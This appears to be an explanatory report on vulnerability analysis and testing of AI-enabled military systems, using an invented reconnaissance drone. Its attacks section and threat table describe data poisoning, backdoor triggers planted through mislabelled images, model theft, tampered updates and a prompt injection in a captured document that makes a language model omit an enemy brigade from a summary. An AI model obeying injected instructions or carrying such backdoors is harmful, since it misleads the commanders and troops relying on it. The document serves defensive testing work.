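# Vulnerability analysis and pre-deployment testing of AI-enabled military systems

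## What counts as a vulnerability in a military AI system

Vulnerability analysis of a military AI system is the search for ways the system can fail at its task, either by accident or through enemy action. Armed forces do much of this work in testing, before they field the system, and a US statute has called for such studies since 2023. The analysis covers AI-enabled military applications, meaning weapons, sensors, planning tools and staff tools in which a trained model does part of the work. These systems need not be autonomous. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of getting the task done.

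One example of a military AI system is a small drone with a camera. A model draws a box around each armoured vehicle in the video, and an operator watching the screen decides what to report.

Every object-detection model makes some mistakes on ordinary images. For example, a model may fail to detect a tank half hidden behind a barn, even on a clear day and over terrain like that in its training images.

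Then the unit moves from the desert to a forested region, where the tanks have always been painted woodland green. The model misses several in plain view because its developers trained it on tanks in desert camouflage. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

In the third failure, an enemy in the desert guesses what the training pictures looked like and repaints its tanks green, so the drone flies its usual route and marks nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) describes this tactic against a similar, hypothetical target-identification system.

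A vulnerability is a weakness that can make the system fail at its mission, whether an opponent exploits it or ordinary conditions trigger it. Specialists often use a narrower definition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves out flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an attacker. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) distinguishes "vulnerability" from "brittleness" when it sets out what certifiers need to know. The narrow definition makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but it fits the drone badly. The forest and the repainted tank expose the same gap in the training pictures, and a team that looks only for enemy action could overlook that gap until the unit moves.

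Test planners need to consider whether a failure would be an accident or the work of an opponent. Accidents depend more or less on the conditions a system happens to meet, so testers can try to estimate how often they occur, but an opponent looks for the worst case and then repeats it. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore has testers measure average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

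Not every wrong output points to a vulnerability. If the model misses a tank in one frame of video but detects it in the next, the operator still sees the tank and the mission continues. Whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability depends on what the system is for. A weakness that is harmless in a tool for sorting old footage may be serious in one that warns a convoy.

### Why a trained model differs from hand-written software

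A programmer might write a rule that sounds an engine alarm above a set temperature. A tester can read the rule, try a temperature on each side of the limit and be fairly sure how the alarm will behave at other temperatures. Some older AI also follows rules that people wrote and can read. The Department of Defense guidebook treats such AI as "just software", to which the usual test methods apply.

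To build a model that recognises tanks, developers collect pictures, label the vehicles in them and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers don't write the recognition rule themselves. It ends up spread across the parameters, and a person generally cannot work it out by inspecting them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, is based on this difference between logic that comes from patterns in training data and logic that programmers write.

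Gaps and errors in the training data can therefore become part of the rule a model learns. Starck and colleagues point out that a target-identification model needs so many images that analysts cannot check whether each one shows an enemy armoured vehicle, or whether the collection covers every type. Training can also involve chance, so a developer who trains twice on the same images may get two different models. A test result therefore applies to the particular model tested.

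It is also hard to know what the finished model will do, because testers cannot show it every possible picture. Aircraft testers cannot fly every combination of speed, height and weather either, but an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, so they can measure at some points and estimate the rest. They can use physics to predict exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. For most trained models, testers have no comparable theory. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental testers, makes the same point in general terms, stating that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope, the range of conditions within which it behaves predictably. The conditions under which a trained model performs badly may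 be scattered among those under which it performs well, instead of lying at the edge.

A small change in input can also change a model's output sharply. A shift in the light, or a few altered pixels, may cause it to label a tank as a truck. Engineers call this brittleness. It can make failures hard to reproduce in testing, because a crew that flies the same route an hour later gives the model slightly different images.

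Large hand-written programs also contain many faults that nobody listed in advance, but a programmer can usually trace such a fault to a piece of code and change it. Faults in a trained model are seldom so easy to locate, and the common remedy, more training, can change answers that were previously right.

### The main families of attack

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be plainly visible, such as fresh paint on a turret meant to fool a drone's camera. Starck and colleagues compare it to camouflage aimed at a model's perception instead of a human's.

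Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In an example from Starck and colleagues, an enemy paints red stars on vehicles it expects foreign cameras to photograph in peacetime, and the model learns to treat the star as the mark of an armoured vehicle. In wartime, the enemy sends out tanks without stars and paints stars on civilian vehicles.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker might add training pictures in which every tank with a certain roof marking is labelled "truck". The model would then label tanks normally except for those with the marking, which it would label as trucks. A test on ordinary pictures would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger.

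Model theft means working out enough of what a model has learned to copy it or predict its answers. An enemy can do this without access to the model's files. Starck and colleagues give the example of sending out different types of vehicle and noting which ones draw a response. The enemy can then test adversarial inputs on a copy in private, which is useful because inputs that fool one model can also fool another, as Vassilev and colleagues explain.

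Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the kind of model behind chatbots and many staff tools. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a line hidden in a captured document might cause an intelligence summary to leave out an enemy brigade. The attack can do more harm when the model can also take actions, such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer.

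These attacks require very different kinds of access. An attacker using paint needs access only to its own tanks. Poisoning requires some influence over the training data, possibly years before the fighting, and the usual backdoor also requires a way to place the trigger in front of the camera later. Defences do not come with guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues note that mathematicians can often prove a modern cryptographic method secure under stated conditions, but that the widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and people adopt most defences because they seem to work.

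The vocabulary is unsettled, which can cause confusion in a test plan. Many documents call the use of adversarial inputs "evasion". The glossary of the Department of Defense manual includes tampering with validation and testing data in its definition of data poisoning, so an attack of this kind could corrupt a system's evaluation as well as its training. The same glossary defines "extraction" as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, while Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" for an attack that draws out information about the model itself. A contractor who promises an extraction test could reasonably mean either.

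### Who tests, and who decides

In the United States a system normally passes through contractor testing, developmental testing and operational testing before an official decides whether to field it.

The company that builds the system tests it first, under a contract run by a government programme manager, who is responsible for this stage. Under the Department of Defense manual, the manager must also make sure that the government's operational testers can get the training data and the technical details of the model. Without those, the testers would have little to check the company's claims against. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the programme executive officers, the layer of management above programme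 managers.

Developmental testing looks for faults during development and checks that the system meets its specifications. Government test teams do this work, ideally early enough for the developers to change the design. For the drone, they might find that the model performs badly on shaky video despite doing well on still photographs, or that it needs more electrical power than the airframe can supply. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this stage through a Director of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments. The Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major programmes and gives independent advice on others the office oversees. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who issues the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI, is now part of the Under Secretary's organisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon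 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job in the mission. For the drone, this means soldiers operate it in whatever weather and radio problems occur that day. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), an operational test of cybersecurity may also include maintainers, network defenders and the help desk. Operational test agencies within the armed services plan and run the tests.

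The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests and reports to the Secretary and to Congress, independently of the officials who buy the system. This independence is the office's main value. But staff cuts in 2025 left the remaining employees with more work than they could handle, and without the expertise to oversee some programmes, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Department of Defense manual also does not yet apply to generative AI, so a staff tool that runs on a language model has no specific procedures for operational testing.

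The milestone decision authority, the official who approves a programme's move from one phase to the next, decides whether troops get the system, using these testers' reports as advice. This official can field a system with known faults, and sometimes should, if soldiers would otherwise have to use something worse. A named official accepts or refuses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and repair. An autonomous weapon needs a further review before fielding to confirm that its testing was adequate and complete.

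The process is less orderly in practice. Developers retrain models between tests, stages overlap, and the Pentagon's developmental testers expect assessment to continue after fielding. Some steps may also be skipped. The August 2026 War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a Pentagon Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive testing requirements not set by statute.

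### The assurance case

By the time of the fielding decision, there may be many results from people who tested different things for different reasons, and someone has to work out what to conclude from them. An assurance case puts this reasoning in writing. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that links the two.

For the drone, the claim might be that a trained crew flying by day over open desert will find an armoured column in time to report it, even if the enemy has repainted its vehicles. The evidence could include the contractor's scores, trial flights with soldiers, and results from a red team, which plays the opponent and tries to make the system fail. The argument must then give reasons to expect that success on those flights, against those disguises, will carry over to the next desert and the next enemy. It is probably the easiest part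 to skimp on, since the evidence looks just as impressive without it. If the unit moves to the forest, the test results are still accurate, but the argument no longer connects them to the place where the drone will fly.

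## Setting the scope: mission, attacker and access

Vulnerability analysis starts with the mission envelope, a statement of the tasks, places, conditions and users for which a programme seeks approval. Without this statement, no one can judge whether a test result will hold where the system will operate.

The drone from the previous section serves as the example again. It is an invented system, and every detail given for it here is invented too. Its envelope might read like this:

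> The drone helps a trained crew of two find columns of three or more armoured vehicles and report them within five minutes of the vehicles entering the camera's view. It flies by day over open desert, at 100 to 300 metres, when visibility is at least three kilometres. The operator checks each detection box by eye before reporting. Crews may not use the boxes to aim weapons.

The wording of the envelope determines what will later count as a failure. Because the target is defined as a column, the model can miss one tank in five without harm, provided the operator sees the others in time. "By day" covers both noon and the period just after dawn, when shadows are much longer than the vehicles. If the contractor tests at noon and the unit patrols at six, both can claim to have followed the text. A narrow envelope is cheaper to test, but it may leave a unit with a drone that it cannot use on half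 its patrols, so future users should help write the envelope.

The team then draws the system boundary, a diagram of the parts whose failure it will examine. For the drone, these are the camera, the onboard model, the radio link that carries the video to the ground, the screen, the operator, and the channel through which the contractor sends new versions of the model.

A scope limited to the model would miss some of the easiest attacks, which go around it. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), a method from Sandia National Laboratories, describes three. An attacker can replace the saved model file, change a setting such as the threshold at which the system acts, or alter the data the model receives during updates or in use. On the drone, the threshold is the score above which the model draws a box. If someone raises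 it slightly, the model stops drawing boxes around faint vehicles, and everything else looks normal.

Accidents can also start outside the model. Engineers often shrink a model to run on a small computer, and the Department of Defense manual on operational testing has testers consider how this affects its performance. Something always stays outside the boundary, such as the satellites that give the drone its position. The team should write down what it assumes about each excluded part, because the assurance case will depend on those assumptions.

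### Ranking failures by their effect on the mission

These parts can fail in far more ways than a team has time to test. A mission-based risk assessment helps the team choose which failures to test, based on how each would affect the mission. The Department of Defense manual requires such an assessment to inform the scope of operational testing.

DoD guidance lists six activities for scoping cyber testing, which are repeated as the programme goes on. Planners examine the cyber requirements, read current threat assessments, map the attack surface (every point where an attacker could get something in or out), work out which parts the mission depends on most, and look at earlier test results. The sixth is the mission-based risk assessment, which uses the results of the other five.

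One way to carry it out is a Cyber Table Top, a discussion run like a wargame. For the drone, soldiers might talk through a patrol while colleagues playing the enemy propose attacks, and the group discusses what the crew would notice and when. DoD's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021) presents the method as a way to help allocate engineering and testing resources. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has since updated its guide to the method (DoW, 2026). A large advantage is that the discussion can take place before a prototype exists. But it cannot show that an attack would work, and a group with nobody who understands image models will probably overlook attacks on them.

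The ranking of the drone's failures depends mostly on whether the crew knows that something has gone wrong. If the radio link dies, the crew sees at once that the picture has gone, and can launch a second drone or ask a patrol to look. A missing detection box can be worse because the crew may not notice it. If a column crosses the screen with no boxes on it, the crew may report the valley clear, and a convoy may then drive in.

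### Who might attack, and from where

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they know, what they can access and what they want. The choice of tests depends most on the attacker's knowledge and access.

An attacker with full knowledge has the model's design, its parameters and the list of things it can recognise. Such an attacker may copy the model and prepare an attack offline, where defenders can hardly detect the work, according to *Full AI Model Access*, an entry on the D3FEND reference site of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. An attacker with partial knowledge might know which publicly available model the contractor started from, or have some of the training images. An attacker with no knowledge sees only what the drone does and how its owners react.

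Attackers tend to learn more about a system over time. The enemy may recover the model file from a drone that crashes behind its lines, so a threat model that assumes the enemy knows nothing could be out of date within a week of the first flights.

Reach is about which parts of the system an attacker can touch:

- **The scene.** The attacker changes what the camera sees. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access* describes this as influencing a model through the place where it collects its data.
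- **The training data.** The attacker changes images or labels before training.
- **The supply chain.** The attacker tampers with a chip, a software package or a ready-made model that the contractor builds on.
- **The network.** The attacker gets into the radio link, the ground station or the server that sends out updates.

An attacker may know a lot about a model but have little ability to interfere with it, or the reverse. An enemy with a full copy of the model may still be able to affect the deployed system only by painting objects that its sensors will see. A worker at a labelling firm can corrupt thousands of training images without knowing what kind of model will be trained on them.

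### Using MITRE's catalogue to find omissions

People who write threat models tend to list the attacks they already know. For example, image specialists will think of stickers and paint, while network specialists will think of passwords. A catalogue of attacks helps each group see what the other would have listed.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists 16 "tactics", which are aims an attacker may have during an attack, such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact, and gives techniques for achieving each one. A scoping team can go through the entries in order and record either a test for each one or a reason for leaving it out. The reasons matter as much as the tests because they allow later readers to dispute an omission.

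For the drone, the reconnaissance entries would lead the team to check whether the contractor's engineers have published a paper naming the model they started from. The supply-chain entries include outside labelling services, whose labels an attacker could change, and downloaded models, which often run saved code as they load. Another entry covers finding out which types of object a model can detect, by querying it repeatedly or reading a configuration file or the documentation. An enemy who learns that the drone has no category for armoured bridge-layers might send those first. The entry on physical countermeasures (reproduced by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data) covers disguises, decoys and printed patterns, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs aimed at the sensor, which a team thinking only about the model could easily overlook.

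Each technique has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has been shown to work in research. The higher grades are "demonstrated" and "realized". Using these ratings as probabilities in a military threat model would be a mistake. MITRE rates evading a model as "realized", but its description of that technique deals with malware detectors and faked biometric checks, so the rating is little evidence of whether paint on a tank would fool a model at 200 metres. Tampering with the hardware supply chain is rated only "feasible", but a state at war may put far more effort into it than a criminal would.

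The catalogue also changes quickly. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By the May 2026 release the total was about 170, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, from the glossary of the training company CyberDefenders. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates it monthly. A claim that a threat model was checked against ATLAS therefore means little without the release number. ATLAS is also limited to adversaries, so it doesn't cover problems such as dust on the lens.

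### Three attackers and a table

The invented drone has three attackers.

A tank battalion knows nothing about the model, but it has noticed that artillery fire tends to follow small drones. It wants to cross the desert without being reported, and it can alter only the scene, using paint, nets, dummy tanks and lamps.

An enemy engineering unit has recovered a crashed drone and copied the model file, so it has full knowledge of the model. It can test disguises on the copy for as long as it likes and pass the best one to the battalion. It also has a jammer that reaches the video link.

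An intelligence service has recruited someone at the firm that labels the contractor's images and is trying to break into the contractor's update server. It starts with partial knowledge, because it has seen the images and the list of vehicle types but not the finished model. If it gets into the server, it will have the model too.

The table ranks their attacks first by consequence, then by plausibility. "High" consequence means the crew fails to report a column and does not know it.

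| Attack | Attacker | Consequence | Plausibility | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint vehicles or cover them with nets | Battalion | High: a column passes unreported | High: needs only paint and nets | Crews fly over vehicles in paint and netting that the developers have never seen |
| Paint on a pattern designed with the copied model | Engineers | High: works against every drone with that model | Medium: needs a readable file and skilled staff | A red team designs patterns from the model's parameters, paints them on vehicles and flies the drone past |
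| Send out an update with a false model or a raised threshold | Intelligence service | High: the whole fleet misses vehicles | Medium: needs a break-in | A red team tries to install altered files and sees whether the drone rejects them |
| Mislabel training images to plant a backdoor | Intelligence service | High: vehicles with the chosen marking get no box | Low: needs long preparation and a marking that stays visible through dust | Auditors recheck a sample of labels, and a red team searches the model for triggers |
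| Jam the video link | Engineers | Medium: the crew loses the picture but knows it | High: jammers are common | Testers jam the link on a range and watch the screen |
| Put out dummy tanks | Battalion | Medium: the crew wastes flights | High: dummies are cheap | Crews search an area that holds real and dummy vehicles |
| Shine a lamp at the camera | Battalion | Low: the glare is obvious and brief | Medium: someone must aim at a moving drone | Technicians measure how much light blinds the camera, and for how long |

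The first results may well change the order. If jamming freezes the screen on its last clear frame without warning, the crew could keep seeing an empty valley after it is no longer empty. Jamming would then belong near the top.

The plausibility column is less reliable than the consequence column. The team can check a consequence by staging the attack, but plausibility is a judgement about an enemy's skill and patience, and the enemy will change its behaviour if the easy attacks stop working. Once the drone passes every paint test, the labelling firm becomes a more attractive target than it was when the team filled in the table. One sensible rule would be to give every high-consequence attack at least one inexpensive test, however unlikely the attack seems. Here that means keeping the label check even if there is no money to search for triggers.

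Accidents need a similar table, with estimated frequency instead of plausibility. For example, low sun occurs twice a day, and testers can use weather service records to estimate how often dust occurs.

### What the government can test, and what the contract decides

The contractor can test almost everything about the model itself because it holds the images, labels, training code and weights. For example, it can retrain the model without a suspect batch of images and see what changes. But it is likely to lack soldiers to act as users, vehicles like the enemy's, and a strong reason to look for faults that would delay its payment.

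Government testers who have only the finished drones can still fly them over repainted vehicles and dummies, jam the link, shine a lamp at the camera and try to load a false update. The other entries in the table require things that the contractor holds.

A red team that has the weights of a drone's image-recognition model can calculate which changes to a picture would hide a tank from the model. A team without the weights has to design its attacks on a substitute model. If those attacks fail against the drone's model, the team has learned little about what an enemy could do after recovering the model from a crashed drone, because the enemy would have more access to it than the government's own testers did.

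Testers with access to the training data can audit its labels and see which vehicles and landscapes are missing from it. They can also confirm that none of their test images were used in training, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

Logs record what the camera captured, what the model returned, and which version and threshold the drone was running. When a crew misses a column on a test flight, logs can show whether the model failed to draw a box, the link dropped the frames, or the operator was looking elsewhere.

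Smith and colleagues rate how much an assessment needs each item. They call training and evaluation data "critical" both for measuring performance and for testing attacks, meaning that a team cannot do the work satisfactorily without them. The trained model is critical for testing attacks and one grade lower for measuring performance. Documentation is rated only "medium", so the contractor's documents cannot replace the data or the model. The rating for training data seems too strict for some of the drone's tests, since testers can check whether the battalion's paint works without the training images. It fits testing for the backdoor much better. A programme can use its own threat model to work out what access its testers need, which is at least as much as each attacker has.

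Buying a system does not automatically give testers this access. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations work with the programme manager on contract terms that would give them the training and validation data, the trained parameters, the training methods and access to the developer's computing environment. The list is open-ended but does not mention logs from drones in service, so a programme that wants them has to add them itself.

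GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 federal AI purchases, describes how such terms get left out. One of the four military purchases was Maven, which picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess. The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

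The case most relevant to testing comes from a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA wanted an AI tool to help draft disaster plans for local communities, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. The existing contract limited the AI terms FEMA could include. Officials told GAO that this limit prevented them from requiring the vendor to do testing after the award.

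Officials at all five agencies in the review reported trouble with data ownership and intellectual property rights. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers and contracting officers, and still wanted more training afterwards. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, in which the vendor supplies outputs on an ongoing basis, and a government that buys AI this way may never hold the model's weights.

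GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how common these gaps are. Its findings concern data rights and testing terms, not weights or logs specifically, but an agency that cannot require a test after awarding a contract is unlikely to get the weights then either. The government has the most leverage while vendors are still competing. Maven officials reported giving several vendors small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger contracts.

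Other programmes may not hear about that. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to record lessons from AI purchases, and the department has agreed to change this. For now, the office buying the invented drone would probably have to work out for itself what to ask for. It would want the weights in a form that testers can load, the images with their labels and sources, logs from every flight, permission to share all of this with the operational testers and the red team, and notice of each retraining, with a right to test again.

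### How a scoping error shows later

An error in the envelope usually comes to light through a dispute between the unit and the contractor. For example, the unit may accurately report that the drone misses vehicles at dawn, even though the contractor tested it by day, as agreed.

A part left outside the boundary can cause failures that are harder to notice. Suppose the team left out the update channel because a separate maintenance contract covers it. The drone passes its tests and goes to the troops. Five months later, the contractor sends out a smaller version of the model to save battery power. The new version draws boxes around fewer distant vehicles, and the crews conclude that there are fewer tanks.

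When a column eventually gets past the drones undetected, investigators find that the test report describes a model the drones no longer carry. They cannot easily tell whether the misses were caused by shrinking the model, retraining it, or someone breaking into the server, because nobody asked for logs of the model version and threshold. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models, and what further testing must follow. In this programme, the people who wrote the test plan had no reason to ask about updates, because those were covered by someone else's contract.

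## Measuring accuracy on test data

Before trying to fool the drone, testers need to know how well it finds vehicles without interference. They show the model pictures whose contents they already know and count its mistakes. The count means little unless the testers also know where the pictures came from and whether the developers had seen them.

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, DoD Manual 5000.101, divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model to the training set, which may contain real pictures, synthetic ones or both. They use the validation set, drawn from the same population, to check how well the model is learning and to tune settings such as the length of training. The test set is used to measure the model after training. It may also come from the same population, and developers and testers share it so that both score the model in the same way.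 The independent test set shares no items with the other three, and the developers never see it.

For the drone, the first three sets might all show the same few dozen tanks on one desert range, recorded by the same camera. The government would build the independent set from its own flights over other deserts. The manual requires this set to use existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for planning, and to represent real operations. It should mix familiar conditions with new ones and allow for faulty inputs, so the testers might add some frames from a camera with a cracked lens.

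Withholding the independent set guards against inflated scores, which can arise without any dishonesty. A contractor that builds 20 versions of a model will naturally deliver the one that scores best on the shared test set. Suppose each version would find 95% of vehicles in the long run. On 400 test vehicles, their scores will vary by chance, and if their errors are unrelated, the luckiest version will score about 97%. The extra two points will disappear on new pictures. Developers who study the failures on the shared set and fix them one by one can inflate the score further.

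This protection weakens each time the testers tell the contractor how the model scored on the independent set, because the contractor learns a little about what the set contains. Under the manual, the set grows over time, which helps as long as the testers withhold the new items from the contractor. Civilian evaluators use withheld data too. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models in some areas on exclusive data.

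The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets. In one paragraph of the manual, developers and testers share the test set, but in another the testers must withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The second paragraph presumably means the independent set, but a contract should specify which set the testers must withhold.

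*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that keeping developers and testers apart makes many methods from machine-learning research inadequate for defence programmes. A researcher who builds and tests the same model can search the training data for the cause of an unexpected error, but a government tester can do so only if the contractor has handed over the data.

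The manual still appears to be in force. A July 2026 copy of the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* lists it with its original date, 9 December 2024, and no changes. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for its parent instruction in June 2026. But some programmes may not have to follow it. The memo that set up the Barrier Removal Board (Department of War, January 2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The dataset rules are department policy, not statute, so the board could probably waive them, although statutes on operational testing would still apply. Readers of the drone's test report would therefore need to check whether the programme had a waiver.

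### Detection, false alarms and precision

Suppose the independent test set contains 400 vehicles and the model finds 380 of them. The detection rate, which the manual calls recall, is the share of vehicles that the model finds, here 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects, such as rocks, huts and wrecks, that the model mistakes for vehicles. Precision is the share of the boxes drawn by the model that contain a vehicle.

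Precision depends on both the model and how common vehicles are. Suppose the camera passes over 10,000 objects on patrol, 100 of them vehicles. The detection rate is still 95%, and the false-alarm rate is 2%.

| | Box drawn | No box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 boxes contain a vehicle, so the model's precision is about 32%. The same model would have a precision of 98% on a test set with 400 vehicles and 400 other objects, because a 2% false-alarm rate would produce only eight false alarms. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects on patrol were vehicles, precision would be below 5%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision where vehicles are rare.

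Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is even less useful. The model in the table is right about 9,797 of the 10,000 objects, or 98%, but a model that never drew a box would be right about 9,900, or 99%.

The manual requires a test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. It does not mention the false-alarm rate, which testers need to work out precision for a place where vehicles are rarer than in the test data. They also need recall (the detection rate) and the false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model find more tanks but also mistake more rocks for tanks, so a contractor could truthfully quote a high detection rate from one threshold and a low false-alarm rate from another. A useful report gives both rates at the threshold the troops will use.

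Counting "other objects" is awkward, because a desert has no fixed number of things that look a bit like tanks. Testers can count false alarms per flying hour instead. If the drone takes ten hours to pass over those 10,000 objects, the crew sees a false box about every three minutes.

### How many trials are enough

Another 400 vehicles would probably have given a slightly different detection rate. Testers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. If p is the measured rate and n the number of trials, the Wilson method, one common choice, gives the ends of a 95% interval as

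(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 380 out of 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.4% to 96.7%. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This result could lead to a dispute if a contract demands a 95% detection rate, because a model with a true rate of 93% would score at least this well about 7% of the time.

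The team wants to show that some failures almost never happen. Suppose the unit will accept the drone only if the crew misses a column on fewer than 1% of passes. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the testers need 0.99ⁿ to be 0.05 or less. So n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 298.1, which means 299 passes with no failures. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same results.

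These totals assume no failures. A single failure raises the first from 299 to 473. Good systems will also often fail a test that allows no failures. If the crew misses a column on 0.5% of passes, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 passes without a miss.

Testing for false alarms takes similar numbers of examples. For 90% of the boxes drawn in the table's desert example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, testers would have to run the system on 2,995 rocks, huts and wrecks without one false alarm. They could do this in an afternoon with stored pictures, but an army is unlikely to stage 2,995 drives by an armoured column.

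All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Trials are independent when the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second yields 300 pictures of the same tank, which is enough to reach the count of 299 but provides little more evidence than one trial.

The 400 vehicles have a milder form of this problem if they came from 20 flights with 20 vehicles each. Vehicles on one flight share the same light and dust, so the model tends to find or miss them together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r measures how closely results within a group agree, with 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. If m is 20 and r is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The 400 vehicles provide about as much information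 as 83 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 88% to 98%.

Linked misses matter even more for the mission, because the crew is looking for columns of three or more vehicles. If the model misses 5% of vehicles and the misses are unrelated, it will miss an entire column of three about once in 8,000 columns. If whatever hides one vehicle also hides the others, the model will miss one column in 20. Its detection rate is 95% in both cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and linked misses are one reason.

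Correcting for grouping does not help if the trials were run in conditions unlike those where the system will be used. The interval around 95% reflects only the chance variation from sampling these 400 vehicles in the places where the testers looked. It does not include the added uncertainty of using the system somewhere new, such as a different desert.

### What happens when conditions change

Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force officer for intelligence and surveillance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up that December. The program did well at first, when one sensor gave it slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When the testers used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost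 directly overhead, the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, so the result does not mean that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. Defense One does not report the accuracy with the first sensor or the number of images from either sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the account which change lowered accuracy. The account is reasonable evidence that accuracy can collapse when conditions change, but it is a poor guide to how far accuracy usually falls.

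The model's high confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. A confidence threshold filters out errors only if the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong. A model that is 90% confident but right a quarter of the time gives users almost no warning of its errors, and a higher threshold might not have helped much.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness comes from having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians to fill such gaps, but armed forces, which may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little else, cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from a new angle.

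Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition in SAR images mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks identify about 99% of them correctly under its standard conditions. But *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, notes that the backgrounds in MSTAR are strongly correlated. Recognition rates can stay high even when the vehicle is absent from the image, apparently because a network can learn the ground around each vehicle.

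*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a much larger replacement dataset of 194,324 images, covering 40 vehicle types in five scenes. A laboratory at China's National University of Defense Technology built the dataset, according to *SAR-GTR* (2025), and the vehicles are civilian.

The new set has a similar weakness. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) removed the vehicle from the images, leaving only the background. The network still named the vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time, whereas random guessing among 40 equally common types would be right 2.5% of the time. In tests on an unfamiliar scene, removing the background raised accuracy by eight points.

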